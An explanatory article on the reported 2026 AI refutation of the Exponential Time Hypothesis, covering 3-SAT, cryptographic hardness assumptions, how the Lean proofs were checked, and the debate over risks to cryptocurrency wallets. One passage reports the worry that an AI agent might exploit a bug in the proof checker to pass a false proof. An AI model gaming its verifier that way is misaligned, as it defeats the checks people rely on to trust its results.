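# What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis means for cryptography

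## The hypothesis and the assumptions behind cryptography

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a conjecture in computational complexity theory, the part of computer science that studies how much work a problem requires. It holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a simple kind of logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, whatever method one uses. *Complexity of k-SAT* (Impagliazzo and Paturi, 1999) stated the hypothesis under that name, and for 27 years researchers assumed it in proofs that other problems have no fast solution. In October 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute it. Researchers usually shorten the name to ETH, which is also the ticker symbol of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, but the two are unrelated.

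Encryption and digital signatures also rely on problems that nobody can solve quickly, so the refutation worried people who use them, including holders of cryptocurrency. Whether the worry is justified depends on the kind of hardness cryptography needs, which differs in several ways from the kind the hypothesis describes.

### 3-SAT and the 1999 conjecture

A 3-SAT problem consists of true/false variables and a list of rules, each of which mentions at most three variables. The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables obeys every rule. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, picture the variables as on/off switches and give an example with three switches and two rules: "switch 1 or switch 2 is on", and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". The answer is yes, because five of the eight possible settings obey both rules: the four with switch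 2 on, and the one with switch 2 off and the other two on. The answer becomes no if two more rules are added, that switch 2 is off and that at least one of switches 1 and 3 is off. With switch 2 off, the original rules force switches 1 and 3 on, which the last rule forbids.

The obvious method is brute force, which means trying every setting of the variables. Each extra variable doubles the number of settings, so n variables have 2^n. Dias and Lima give the example of 100 switches, which have about 10^30 settings. A machine that checked a billion settings a second would need some 40 trillion years to try them all.

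Cleverer methods are much faster. *Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (Kovacs-Deak, 2021) lists a 3-SAT algorithm by Timon Hertli that makes random choices and takes about 1.308^n steps, or roughly 2^(0.39n), which is less than a trillion for 100 variables. Running times can be shorter still in practice. Impagliazzo and Paturi cited experiments in which a standard search procedure took about 2^(n/17) steps on the hardest 3-SAT formulas. At that rate, formulas with 100 variables are easy to solve and those with 2,000 are infeasible. All these running times have the form 2^(cn). A smaller c makes larger formulas solvable in practice, but doubling the number of variables still squares the number of steps.

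The conjecture was that every algorithm follows this pattern. Impagliazzo and Paturi considered k-SAT, in which each rule may mention up to k variables. They defined s_k as the infimum of all δ for which some algorithm solves k-SAT in time proportional to 2^(δn), which is roughly the smallest constant achievable in the exponent. The hypothesis is that s_k is above zero for every k ≥ 3. For 3-SAT, this means that there is a fixed c above zero such that every algorithm needs time 2^(cn) in the worst case. The hypothesis does not fix the value of c, which could be a third or a millionth. To refute it, an algorithm has to run faster than 2^(cn) for every positive c once n is large enough. Complexity theorists write such a running time as 2^(o(n)) and call it subexponential.

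The case for the hypothesis was only that many people had failed to find subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT and for problems equivalent to it. Every k-SAT algorithm known by 1999 took exponential time. In a companion paper, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane devised a kind of translation between problems that preserves subexponential running times, and used it to show that many other search problems have subexponential algorithms if and only if 3-SAT does. *On the Complexity of k-SAT* (2001), the journal version of Impagliazzo and Paturi's original paper, lists five equivalent forms of the hypothesis. One of them concerns deciding whether some input makes a logic circuit output "true", for circuits whose size is proportional to the number of inputs. A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT would have solved all these problems in subexponential time, which Impagliazzo and Paturi took as "at least intuitive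 evidence" that no such algorithm exists.

### P versus NP

The hypothesis is related to the better-known P versus NP problem, which is the question of whether two classes of problems are the same. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. 3-SAT is in NP because a computer can check a given setting in one pass through the rules. If P and NP are the same, every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

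*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of complexity theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, illustrates the gap between checking a solution and finding one with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying every group. Tens of thousands of problems, including this one, 3-SAT and the travelling salesman problem, can be translated into one another, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would solve them all and make P equal to NP. These problems are called NP-complete.

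P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when that post appeared. Nine days earlier, the same blog had reported a computer-checked proof by Anthropic of an algebraic counterpart. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) ranked it as the year's most important result in the field. The proof shows that no polynomial-size scheme of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a formula that combines the entries of a table of numbers. This is a hardness result, the opposite of a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, and it does not settle P versus NP.

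The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP and implies it. If P equalled NP, 3-SAT would have a polynomial-time algorithm, and the hypothesis would be false because any polynomial is smaller than 2^(cn) for large enough n, however small the positive constant c is. Refuting the hypothesis does not prove that P = NP, because an algorithm can run in less than exponential time and still take more than polynomial time.

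*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from a 1990 paper by Stearns and Hunt that shows how far refuting the hypothesis is from proving P = NP. The "power index" of a problem is, roughly, the smallest α for which an algorithm solves inputs of length L in time 2^(L^α). An exponential running time corresponds to an index of 1, and 2^(√L) to an index of one half. The algorithms of October 2026 are consistent with an index of exactly 1 for satisfiability, which is what Stearns and Hunt conjectured. For P to equal NP, the index would have to fall to 0. Even that would not be enough, because a quasi-polynomial algorithm, which takes time L raised to a power of log L, also has an index of 0. The running time would have to fall further, to a fixed power of L.

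A proof that P equals NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, but not necessarily in practice, according to Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quoted in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). For example, an algorithm that takes L^100 steps on an input of length L runs in polynomial time but is far too slow to use.

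### What cryptography has to assume

Nobody has proved that the encryption in everyday use is secure. A proof would have to rule out every fast attack, including attacks that no one has thought of, and it would also settle P versus NP. Cryptographers instead rely on a hardness assumption, an unproved statement that a certain problem has no efficient solution. The most famous is that nobody can efficiently recover two large prime numbers from their product.

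Impagliazzo (1995) pointed out in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* that no theory explains why factoring should be hard. Confidence that it is hard rested on some twenty years of intense research that had found no good method, though existing methods had improved greatly over the same period. Impagliazzo called the existence of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret, "fragile at best".

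A reduction connects an assumption to a cryptosystem. It translates one problem into another so that solving the second solves the first. In a typical security proof, the reduction goes from the hard problem to the cryptosystem, so anyone who broke the system could use the break to solve the problem. The direction of a reduction matters. One can translate factoring into 3-SAT by writing the steps of multiplication as rules and asking for two factors that give the right product. A sufficiently fast 3-SAT algorithm could therefore be used to factor numbers. Nobody knows a translation the other way, so a fast factoring method could leave 3-SAT as hard as ever.

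Translating one problem into another also usually makes it bigger, which weakens any lower bound or speed-up that carries over. Brunner and colleagues give many examples, including the classic translation of 3-SAT into planar 3-SAT, a version that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. This translation can square the size of the problem, so a lower bound of the form 2^(cn) for 3-SAT becomes only 2^(c√n) for planar 3-SAT. Likewise, a modest speed-up for 3-SAT can give an attacker no advantage if translating the search for a key into 3-SAT produces many more variables than the key has bits.

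The hypothesis also falls short of what cryptography needs because it concerns only the worst case. It holds that every algorithm is slow on some 3-SAT formulas. A program that solved nearly all formulas in a second but got stuck on a rare few would not have refuted it. A cryptosystem with the same weakness would be worthless, because users' keys are chosen at random and would almost never produce one of the hard cases. Cryptography needs average-case hardness, which means that randomly generated instances are hard with near certainty. According to lecture notes from MIT, Leonid Levin made this idea precise by pairing each problem with a probability distribution over its inputs. The same problem can be easy under one distribution and hard under another.

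Cryptography needs hard random instances whose answers the legitimate user knows. A one-way function f, which is easy to compute and hard to invert, provides them. The user picks a random x and publishes y = f(x), and everyone else has to find an input that gives y. In the standard definition, which lecture slides from the University of Amsterdam set out, f takes polynomial time to compute, and every polynomial-time attacker, even a randomized one, succeeds on a random n-bit input with only negligible probability. "Negligible" means smaller than 1/n^c for every fixed c, once n is large enough. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate one-way function.

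If P equalled NP, there would be no one-way functions. *The Five Worlds of Impagliazzo* (Andrews, 2011) gives a short argument. To invert f on a given y, guess an x and check whether f(x) = y. Checking is easy, so the search is an NP problem, and if P = NP, every such search can be done in polynomial time. It is unknown whether P ≠ NP guarantees that one-way functions exist.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

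Impagliazzo's 1995 paper illustrated this gap with five possible worlds, any of which might be ours. He explained them through a contest between the young Carl Friedrich Gauss and a vengeful schoolteacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to pose a problem that Gauss cannot solve and then show the class the answer.

In Algorithmica, P equals NP, or something with the same practical effect is true. Grouse cannot stump Gauss, because Gauss can turn any method of checking an answer into a method of finding it. Computers would design optimal circuits and find mathematical proofs more or less automatically. They would also break any code, and people could identify themselves over a network only by a physical measurement that nobody could forge.

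In Heuristica, P and NP differ, but NP problems are easy on average. Hard instances exist, but they are hard to find. Professor Grouse might work for a week to find a problem that takes his student Gauss a day to solve. This is hardly better for security than Algorithmica, because legitimate users would have to work about as hard to create a puzzle as an eavesdropper does to solve it, and eavesdroppers are usually willing to work harder.

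In Pessiland, the world Impagliazzo liked least, random instances of some NP problems are hard, but one-way functions do not exist. Computational Complexity's *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004) explains that one can create hard problems there, but not hard problems to which one knows the solution. Grouse can finally give Gauss problems he cannot solve, but Grouse cannot solve them either, and a puzzle that nobody can answer cannot be used to distinguish a legitimate user from an impostor.

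One-way functions exist in Minicrypt, and Grouse wins by choosing the answer first and computing the problem from it. Two people who already share a short secret key can exchange long private messages, and anyone can sign documents digitally. But two people who have never met cannot agree on a secret over a public channel. That is possible only in Cryptomania, where Grouse and a favourite pupil can talk in front of the whole class and still agree on a problem that they can answer and Gauss cannot. Impagliazzo thought the real world looked most like Cryptomania, because nobody had broken the public-key systems of the day.

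P and NP differ in four of these worlds, but two of the four, Heuristica and Pessiland, have no useful cryptography. A proof of P ≠ NP would therefore not show that encryption is safe. A proof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would not have shown this either, since the hypothesis is also about the worst case. Such a proof would have ruled out only Algorithmica, at least in the strict sense of P = NP. The refutation rules out none of the five worlds, because they are distinguished by what can be done in polynomial time, and the new 3-SAT algorithms are slower than that. Impagliazzo also deliberately left aside whether a given polynomial-time algorithm would be fast enough to run, so the worlds describe what is possible in principle and can't be used to judge whether a particular key is safe.

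### The cryptography in use

Deployed systems fall into four broad families. Symmetric ciphers such as AES scramble a message with a secret key that the sender and receiver share. Hash functions such as SHA-256 condense a file of any length into a short fingerprint that nobody should be able to reverse or forge. People trust both because decades of attempts to break them have failed; neither is based on a famous mathematical problem.

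RSA, which dates from the 1970s, is used for both encryption and signatures. Each user has a public key that contains the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who could factor that product could read the user's messages and forge the user's signature.

In elliptic-curve signature schemes, the private key is a large number, and the public key is the point you get by adding a fixed point on the curve to itself that many times. Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets authorise payments with these signatures, so anyone who could compute the private key from the public key could spend the owner's coins.

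Lattice-based schemes hide the private key in a problem about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, such as solving a large system of linear equations with small random errors added. They are the main family of post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. NIST published the first standards for them in 2024.

In Impagliazzo's terms, symmetric ciphers and hash functions need only Minicrypt, as do signatures in principle, while public-key encryption needs Cryptomania. In 1995, an efficient method for factoring and the related discrete-logarithm problem would have left no candidate for public-key encryption. Lattice problems have since provided one, and RSA and elliptic curves are being replaced. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in July on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), called this a historic transition. Green thought there could be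 no better time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in cryptosystems, unless AI undermines all the hard problems at once or the real world is Minicrypt, where no public-key replacement would be secure.

Engineers measure the strength of a system by its security level, the base-2 logarithm of the work required by the best known attack. At 128 bits, an attacker needs about 2^128 operations, or 3 × 10^38. A good symmetric cipher has a security level close to its key length, because nobody knows an attack much better than trying every key. RSA needs much longer keys for the same strength, and a 2,048-bit RSA key has a security level of only about 112 bits. The Exponential Time Hypothesis alone can't tell us the security level of any key, because it describes how the work grows as the problem becomes larger without limit, while a security level describes known attacks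 on a key of one particular size.

### Two meanings of "subexponential"

The announcement that 3-SAT has a subexponential algorithm sounds worse to a cryptographer than to a complexity theorist, because the two often use "subexponential" for very different running times. In complexity theory, the term covers every running time of the form 2^(o(n)), including 2^(n/log n), whose exponent is only slightly less than linear. Cryptographers tend to have in mind the running times of the best factoring methods, whose exponent grows roughly like the cube root of the length of the number. A comparison at two sizes shows the difference (logarithms are to base 2).

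| Running time | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2^n (brute force) | 2^1,000 | 2^1,000,000 |
| 2^(n/log n) | about 2^100 | about 2^50,000 |
| 2^(n^(1/3)) | 2^10, or 1,024 | 2^100 |

At n = 1,000, an algorithm that takes 2^(n^(1/3)) steps finishes instantly, while one that takes 2^(n/log n) steps needs about 10^30. The cube-root algorithm does not need that many steps until n reaches about a million. On the scale of Stearns and Hunt, 2^(n/log n) has a power index of 1, the same as brute force, and 2^(n^(1/3)) has an index of one third. Real factoring methods are slower than the bare cube root suggests because their exponents contain further factors, so a 2,048-bit RSA key is rated at about 112 bits of security rather than 13.

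The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 are subexponential only in the complexity theorist's sense. According to Brunner and colleagues, the exponent in their proven running time is n log log n/√(log n), which is larger than n/log n for large n, so the proven bound is weaker than the one in the middle row of the table.

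## The proofs and how they were checked

### The theorem

OpenAI's algorithm counts solutions. Its input is a k-CNF formula, the technical name for the list of rules in a k-SAT problem, and its output is the number of settings that obey every rule. For the earlier example with three switches and two rules, the output is five. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time for n variables and m rules, for every fixed k, as

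(n + m)^(O(1)) × 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))).

The first factor is a polynomial and hardly matters next to the second when n is large. The O in the second factor stands for a constant multiplier, which determines how large a formula must be before the algorithm is useful. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the algorithm makes no random choices and needs only polynomial memory.

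Counting the solutions also shows whether any exist, so the algorithm solves k-SAT. Its exponent is a constant times n times log log n/√(log n), and that fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows. The running time is therefore subexponential, and s_k, the smallest achievable constant in the exponent, is zero for every k, which refutes the hypothesis. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when n is 65,536 and still one half when n is 2^256, a number with 78 digits.

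Under the counting version of the hypothesis, counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula takes exponential time. This was the safer conjecture, because counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. A fast algorithm that found one solution without counting the rest would not by itself have refuted it. OpenAI's algorithm counts all the solutions, so it refutes both versions.

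The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis goes further, holding that for every ε above zero there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n). In other words, s_k approaches 1 as k increases, and no algorithm does much better than brute force when the rules are long enough. Since s_k is zero for every k, this conjecture is also false. However, Brunner and colleagues point out that the new algorithms need a fixed limit on the length of the rules, and that nobody has refuted the corresponding conjecture for formulas whose rules can have any length.

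Brunner and colleagues also give a running time of 2^(O(L/√(log L))), where L is the length of the whole formula. This improves on the general bound when each variable appears in only a handful of rules, because L is then proportional to n and the factor log log n disappears from the exponent. If the variables appear in many rules, L can be much larger than n, and the general bound is better.

### Discovery and publication

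Models at both companies found their algorithms on 16 October 2026, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Anthropic reported that its model worked without human input and produced 14 million tokens (word fragments).

*ETH Is Dead* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post, reports that by 17 October OpenAI had a version of its proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A version for human readers took longer. Novaknown cites a report in the magazine *Science* that the first draft was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. The resulting 67-page manuscript, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, lists OpenAI as its only author. Papers that build on it, such as *Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set* (2026), cite the revision of 25 October.

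OpenAI announced the theorem on 26 October, together with results in harmonic analysis and quantum field theory. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the manuscripts as a form of raw research data that outside experts would help turn into scientific understanding.

Anthropic released a separate paper the same day, *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Its author is the company's model Claude, according to the reference list of *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026). Like OpenAI's algorithm, this one counts solutions, and its proven running time has the same form. Both companies' papers state that their algorithms are not meant to be run, according to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026).

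Within two days, two other researchers, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, each posted a shorter proof that gave up some of the algorithm's speed for clarity. According to Kintali's abstract, reproduced in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026), there is a separate algorithm for each ε > 0, with a running time of 2^(εn) times a polynomial. This is enough to refute the hypothesis because it implies that s_3 = 0.

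On 28 November, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation, an 18-page paper by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who call their proof "elementary and self-contained". They used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, try out constructions and formalise sketches, but they describe the main ideas as their own. Their paper proves the same conclusion in a different way, rather than checking OpenAI's 67 pages line by line, and is short enough for a specialist to read in full. A mistake in one of the companies' manuscripts would therefore no longer be enough to undo the refutation.

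### What the Lean proofs certify

A proof in Lean is code. A small program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. This removes the usual worry that readers of a long proof have missed a mistake. But the kernel only checks the theorem as written in the file, so a person still has to decide whether that is the intended theorem.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easily a Lean statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. It gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The code compiles, but the statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. Nobody could prove this version, so the mistake would be discovered.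 A statement that is true but weaker than intended is harder to notice, because its proof compiles normally. OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers included Lean code for about 290 of them, and for about 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem at all.

The Lean proof of OpenAI's refutation also establishes a slightly weaker bound on the running time than the manuscript does. Popular AI compared the two and found that the formal theorem has (log log n)^2 in the exponent where the manuscript has log log n. The formal theorem's exponent still grows more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

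Anthropic's Lean code covers the main theorem of its paper, according to Novaknown. AI models wrote the code, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and models also compared it with the printed proof. Anthropic acknowledged that no machine can confirm that the formal statement matches the paper. It kept the file containing the statement short so that a reader could check it, but when the paper appeared, Anthropic knew of nobody who had done so.

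Volunteers have since done part of this work. Totó Busnello read both companies' formal statements by hand, but did not compare them with the papers. That comparison matters less than reading the statements for deciding whether the hypothesis is false, because if the statement in the file really describes a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, the hypothesis is false whatever the PDF contains. The definitions are also fairly simple. They cover formulas, settings of variables, and the number of steps a machine takes. By contrast, the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom announced in October, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had yet to meet anyone who had carefully checked the hardest of them.

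Another gap was that both Lean proofs count steps on an idealised computer of the kind theorists use in proofs, while the papers give running times for a model closer to an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, who independently replicates such proofs, pointed out on 26 October that the step from one to the other was informal. On 6 November, Toledo reported computer checks that closed this gap for both companies' proofs. Novaknown lists the remaining limitations: some connecting steps are still in prose, the checks use modified copies of the original files, and Claude agents wrote the connecting code. Toledo also noted that only a reader can judge whether the Lean definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one.

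The kernel could contain a bug that makes it accept a false proof. Breitner (2026) wrote in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and that some people feared an AI agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. The standard precaution is to run a proof through several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. By December, a public collection held 36 such checkers, and Breitner had written another that has been formally proved correct.

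The refutation is unlikely to fail because of a bug of this kind. The bug would have to undermine two formal proofs from rival companies, and it could not affect the argument of Mazor and Pass, which people can follow on paper.

### The open examination

OpenAI also wanted people to study the proof. It approached Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, who brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had formulated the hypothesis. In an open letter, *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, the three examiners told other theoretical computer scientists about the coming release and invited them to take part. They warned, "Our involvement should not be taken as certification of the claim."

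The three examiners took no payment and signed no confidentiality agreement. According to Hermes, they insisted that OpenAI publish all its raw data, and the company also committed to funding a conference. Hermes also reported that, the day before the announcement, OpenAI's own advisory panel on mathematics had recommended that AI companies not show results to chosen experts first, because this gives those experts unequal access and lends their reputation to the company. Releasing everything publicly on 26 October met part of that objection, though they had still known about the result before everyone else. Anthropic appointed no outside reviewers.

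As of 28 November, the examiners had not published a report or set a date for one. They had proposed a virtual meeting before the end of 2026 and were asking the community what form it should take. A conference may follow in 2027. Novaknown, which reported this, added that no person had yet confirmed either company's proof. Impagliazzo had told *Science* that the result was "not 100% certain", and the mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt had told *Scientific American* that nobody understood the papers well enough to judge them.

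Novaknown compared the situation with László Babai's algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure, which stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in the proof. But only people had checked Babai's proof, and Lean is designed to catch errors of that kind. Lance Fortnow, writing on Computational Complexity two days after the announcement, had not verified the proof either but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. The formal proofs justify that confidence, and the shorter proofs have added to it. The examination can still show why the algorithms work, which a successful run of a proof checker does not.

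### What the theorem leaves open

The new algorithms do not settle P versus NP, or even give subexponential algorithms for NP problems in general. According to Computational Complexity, that would require solving 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(o(1))), where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, and the new algorithms are much slower than this.

The speed-up carries over to problems that can be translated into 3-SAT without adding many variables, such as finding the largest set of points in a network with no two of them linked. Other problems don't benefit. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of problems whose solution must form a connected piece of a network. The natural way to express this with rules is to record, for each chosen point, a neighbour that leads back to a common root. Recording one of n points takes about log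 n true/false variables, so the formula needs about n log n variables. With that many variables, the new bound has an exponent larger than n, which is worse than trying every set of points. The best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2^n steps for the same reason.

The theorem bounds the time needed to count the solutions of a formula. It does not cover any named cryptosystem, and it gives no running time for factoring an RSA key, recovering an AES key or forging an elliptic-curve signature. Popular AI noted the day after the announcement that defeating modern encryption would require additional arguments, which OpenAI's result does not supply.

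## What was asked in October 2026 and what experts answered

### The headline and the ticker symbol

On 27 October 2026, the day after the announcement, the cryptocurrency news site Decrypt published Jose Antonio Lanz's article "OpenAI Proves ETH Is False, and Crypto Twitter Has Questions". "Crypto Twitter" means the people who discuss cryptocurrency on X. Most of them use ETH to mean ether, so to them the headline seems to mean that OpenAI has exposed a major currency as a fake.

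The conjecture had its name long before the Ethereum network started in 2015. OpenAI's theorem does not mention Ethereum or any other blockchain, and it has the same bearing on Bitcoin or a bank's website as on ether.

A wallet is safe only as long as nobody can compute its private key from its public key, and nobody has proved that this is hard. Nobody had proved that 3-SAT takes exponential time either, and the refutation showed that it doesn't. An owner of ether or bitcoin could reasonably ask whether the new algorithm helps to find private keys, and whether AI will soon find another algorithm that does. Specialists can judge the first question by studying the algorithm. The second calls for a forecast, and cryptographers and wallet makers had been arguing about it for almost three weeks when OpenAI announced the refutation.

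### Drake's warning

The argument started on 6 October, when OpenAI published several hundred mathematical results found by its models. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) counted 372 and called the day one of the biggest in mathematical history. Many of the results he picked out were proofs about the limits of computation, but some were faster methods of calculation. One multiplies two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^(9/4) steps, where earlier methods took about n^2.37. Computers could already do this quickly, and doing it faster does not reveal anybody's key. But an AI model had beaten specialists who had worked on the problem for decades. Aaronson added that hardly anyone understood the proofs yet, so it was hard to tell what else their methods might do.

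Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, posted a warning on X the next day, which *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* (Stone, 2026) describes in detail. Drake thought it reasonable to prepare for a break of ECDSA, the elliptic-curve signature scheme that Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets use, "in the worst case in months not years". His reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics, including the release of 6 October, rather than any known weakness in the scheme.

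Until then, the usual deadline for replacing ECDSA had been "Q-day", the day a quantum computer can break it. Google's quantum researchers had estimated in March that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break Bitcoin's curve in minutes. This was lower than earlier estimates but still far beyond any existing machine. Drake argued that AI might first find a method that works on ordinary computers, in which case nobody would have to wait for quantum hardware.

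Drake defined a break as recovering a private key in about a week on hardware that already exists, such as a large cluster of graphics processors. A method that cut the attacker's work by a factor of a thousand would be a major event in cryptography, but it would not meet this definition. It would only lower a security level of 128 bits to about 118, which is still far more work than existing hardware can do in a week. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not come close to meeting the definition, because it gives no running time for recovering a private key.

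As a precaution, Drake suggested what he called "bunker mode", which means moving funds to an address that has never sent a payment. This helps because an ordinary Bitcoin address shows only a hash of the public key. When the owner spends from the address, the key itself appears on the blockchain, where anyone can read it. Until then, someone who can compute private keys from public keys, but can't reverse the hash, doesn't have the public key they need.

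Many coins lack this protection. Rafael Schultze-Kraft, a co-founder of the data company Glassnode, counted about 6.26 million bitcoins at addresses with visible public keys, roughly 31% of the supply, up from 24.8% in early 2021. About 4.33 million of them are at addresses that people used again to receive coins after spending from them. The remaining 1.94 million or so are at types of address that always show the public key.

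### The replies to Drake

Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, dismissed the warning as FUD (fear, uncertainty and doubt). He saw "no evidence whatsoever" that the decades-old mathematics behind elliptic curves had weakened. He argued that an AI's ability to prove difficult theorems does not show that it can solve the particular problem on which ECDSA rests. Lucien Bourdon, an analyst at the wallet maker Trezor, told the news site The Block that no credible published research had undermined the mathematics of ECDSA.

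Drake described a worst case and Lindell described the evidence so far, and both could be right on the facts. They disagreed over whether general progress in mathematics is evidence about one specific problem. In Lindell's favour, a model can prove hundreds of theorems without making any progress on elliptic curves, which have withstood decades of study. But those decades show what people have been able to find, and are weaker evidence if AI can find things that people can't.

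The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, nineteen days after Drake's post, strengthened Drake's side of the argument. Researchers had looked for a subexponential 3-SAT algorithm for 27 years, and most had concluded that none existed before AI models found one. The refutation did not affect Lindell's factual claim, because ECDSA's security rests on a different problem from 3-SAT.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, accepted that the risk was real but advised owners not to rush to move their funds. He said he had lost more to botched migrations than to hacks. A mistake in setting up a new wallet can lose the money for good, even if no one ever breaks ECDSA.

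Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly pointed out that bunker mode protects coins only until their owner spends them, since spending reveals the public key. Qureshi instead proposed a "cryptographic recovery mode", in which networks would add a backup signature scheme based on hash functions in advance and switch it on if ECDSA failed. This would protect people who need to use their coins, but it requires a whole network to agree on a change, which can take years. BIP-360, Bitcoin's proposal for resisting quantum computers, was still a draft when Stone wrote on 24 October.

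Lindell's dismissal was accurate about the published evidence, but other cryptographers were less confident. Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University shared Drake's concerns, according to The Block. In mid-October, The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that OpenAI's release had made some of the world's leading cryptographers worry about what AI could find as its mathematics continued to improve.

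Some public discussion was much looser. On the podcast *Moonshots* on 21 October, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya imagined someone using AI to empty the wallet of Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unknown creator, and profiting from the fall in price. Palihapitiya expected that someone would eventually hack Bitcoin and that its value would go to zero. His co-host Alexander Wissner-Gross cited a recent post by Anthropic as a sign that AI models could probably carry out "astonishing inversion attacks against crypto systems".

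Anthropic's post, published on 16 October, described how its model Claude had traced the way the US government's official elliptic curves were generated in the late 1990s, which had long been a mystery. Anthropic said explicitly that this was not an attack, that it revealed no weakness in the curves, and that nobody needed to take any action. Bitcoin also uses a different curve. Within five days, a popular podcast was presenting the result as evidence that AI could break wallets. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis could be misread in the same way, especially since its abbreviation, ETH, is also the ticker symbol for Ethereum's currency.

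### Answers after the announcement

Drake's warning and the replies to it all came before 26 October, so Lindell's "no evidence whatsoever" was not about OpenAI's theorem. Drake did not predict the theorem.

The newsletter Popular AI cautioned on 27 October that an attack on encryption would need further arguments. It also stressed that the hypothesis was a conjecture and never a fundamental law of computer science. This is partly reassuring, since the refutation did not overturn anything researchers had proved, but the security of a wallet also rests on a conjecture.

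Specialists who explained the result that week focused on complexity theory. Cook, a mathematical consultant who also writes about cryptography, noted on 27 October that P versus NP was still open, but did not discuss encryption.

In a 28 October post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gave a more specific reason for caution: translating other NP problems into 3-SAT adds variables. One of his examples was Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. The best known algorithm for a list of n numbers still takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, and the refutation does not improve on that.

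Fortnow did not mention cryptography, but the same reasoning applies to the search for a private key. Anyone who claims that the theorem endangers wallets has to show that translating this search into 3-SAT keeps the problem small enough. Fortnow also pointed out that the consequences of the hypothesis are not necessarily false just because the hypothesis is, since they may still be true for other reasons.

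By 7 November, the discussion had reached the general technology press. Alkan (2026), in *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*, wrote that the result changes nothing for real-world software, because the hypothesis concerns what happens as problems grow without limit, and an algorithm can refute it while being faster only on unimaginably large inputs. Alkan's examples were chip design and logistics, where companies routinely use programs that solve satisfiability problems. Alkan did not discuss encryption separately.

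Fortnow's and Alkan's reasons are independent, which strengthens the case against an immediate danger. If a specialist found a compact way to write the search for a key as a 3-SAT formula, the published algorithms would still be too slow to solve it, and if someone made the algorithms much faster, an attacker would still need the compact formula. Drake had been worried about direct attacks on elliptic curves or factoring, which don't go through 3-SAT, so neither reason applies to them.

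### How far expert opinion can settle the matter

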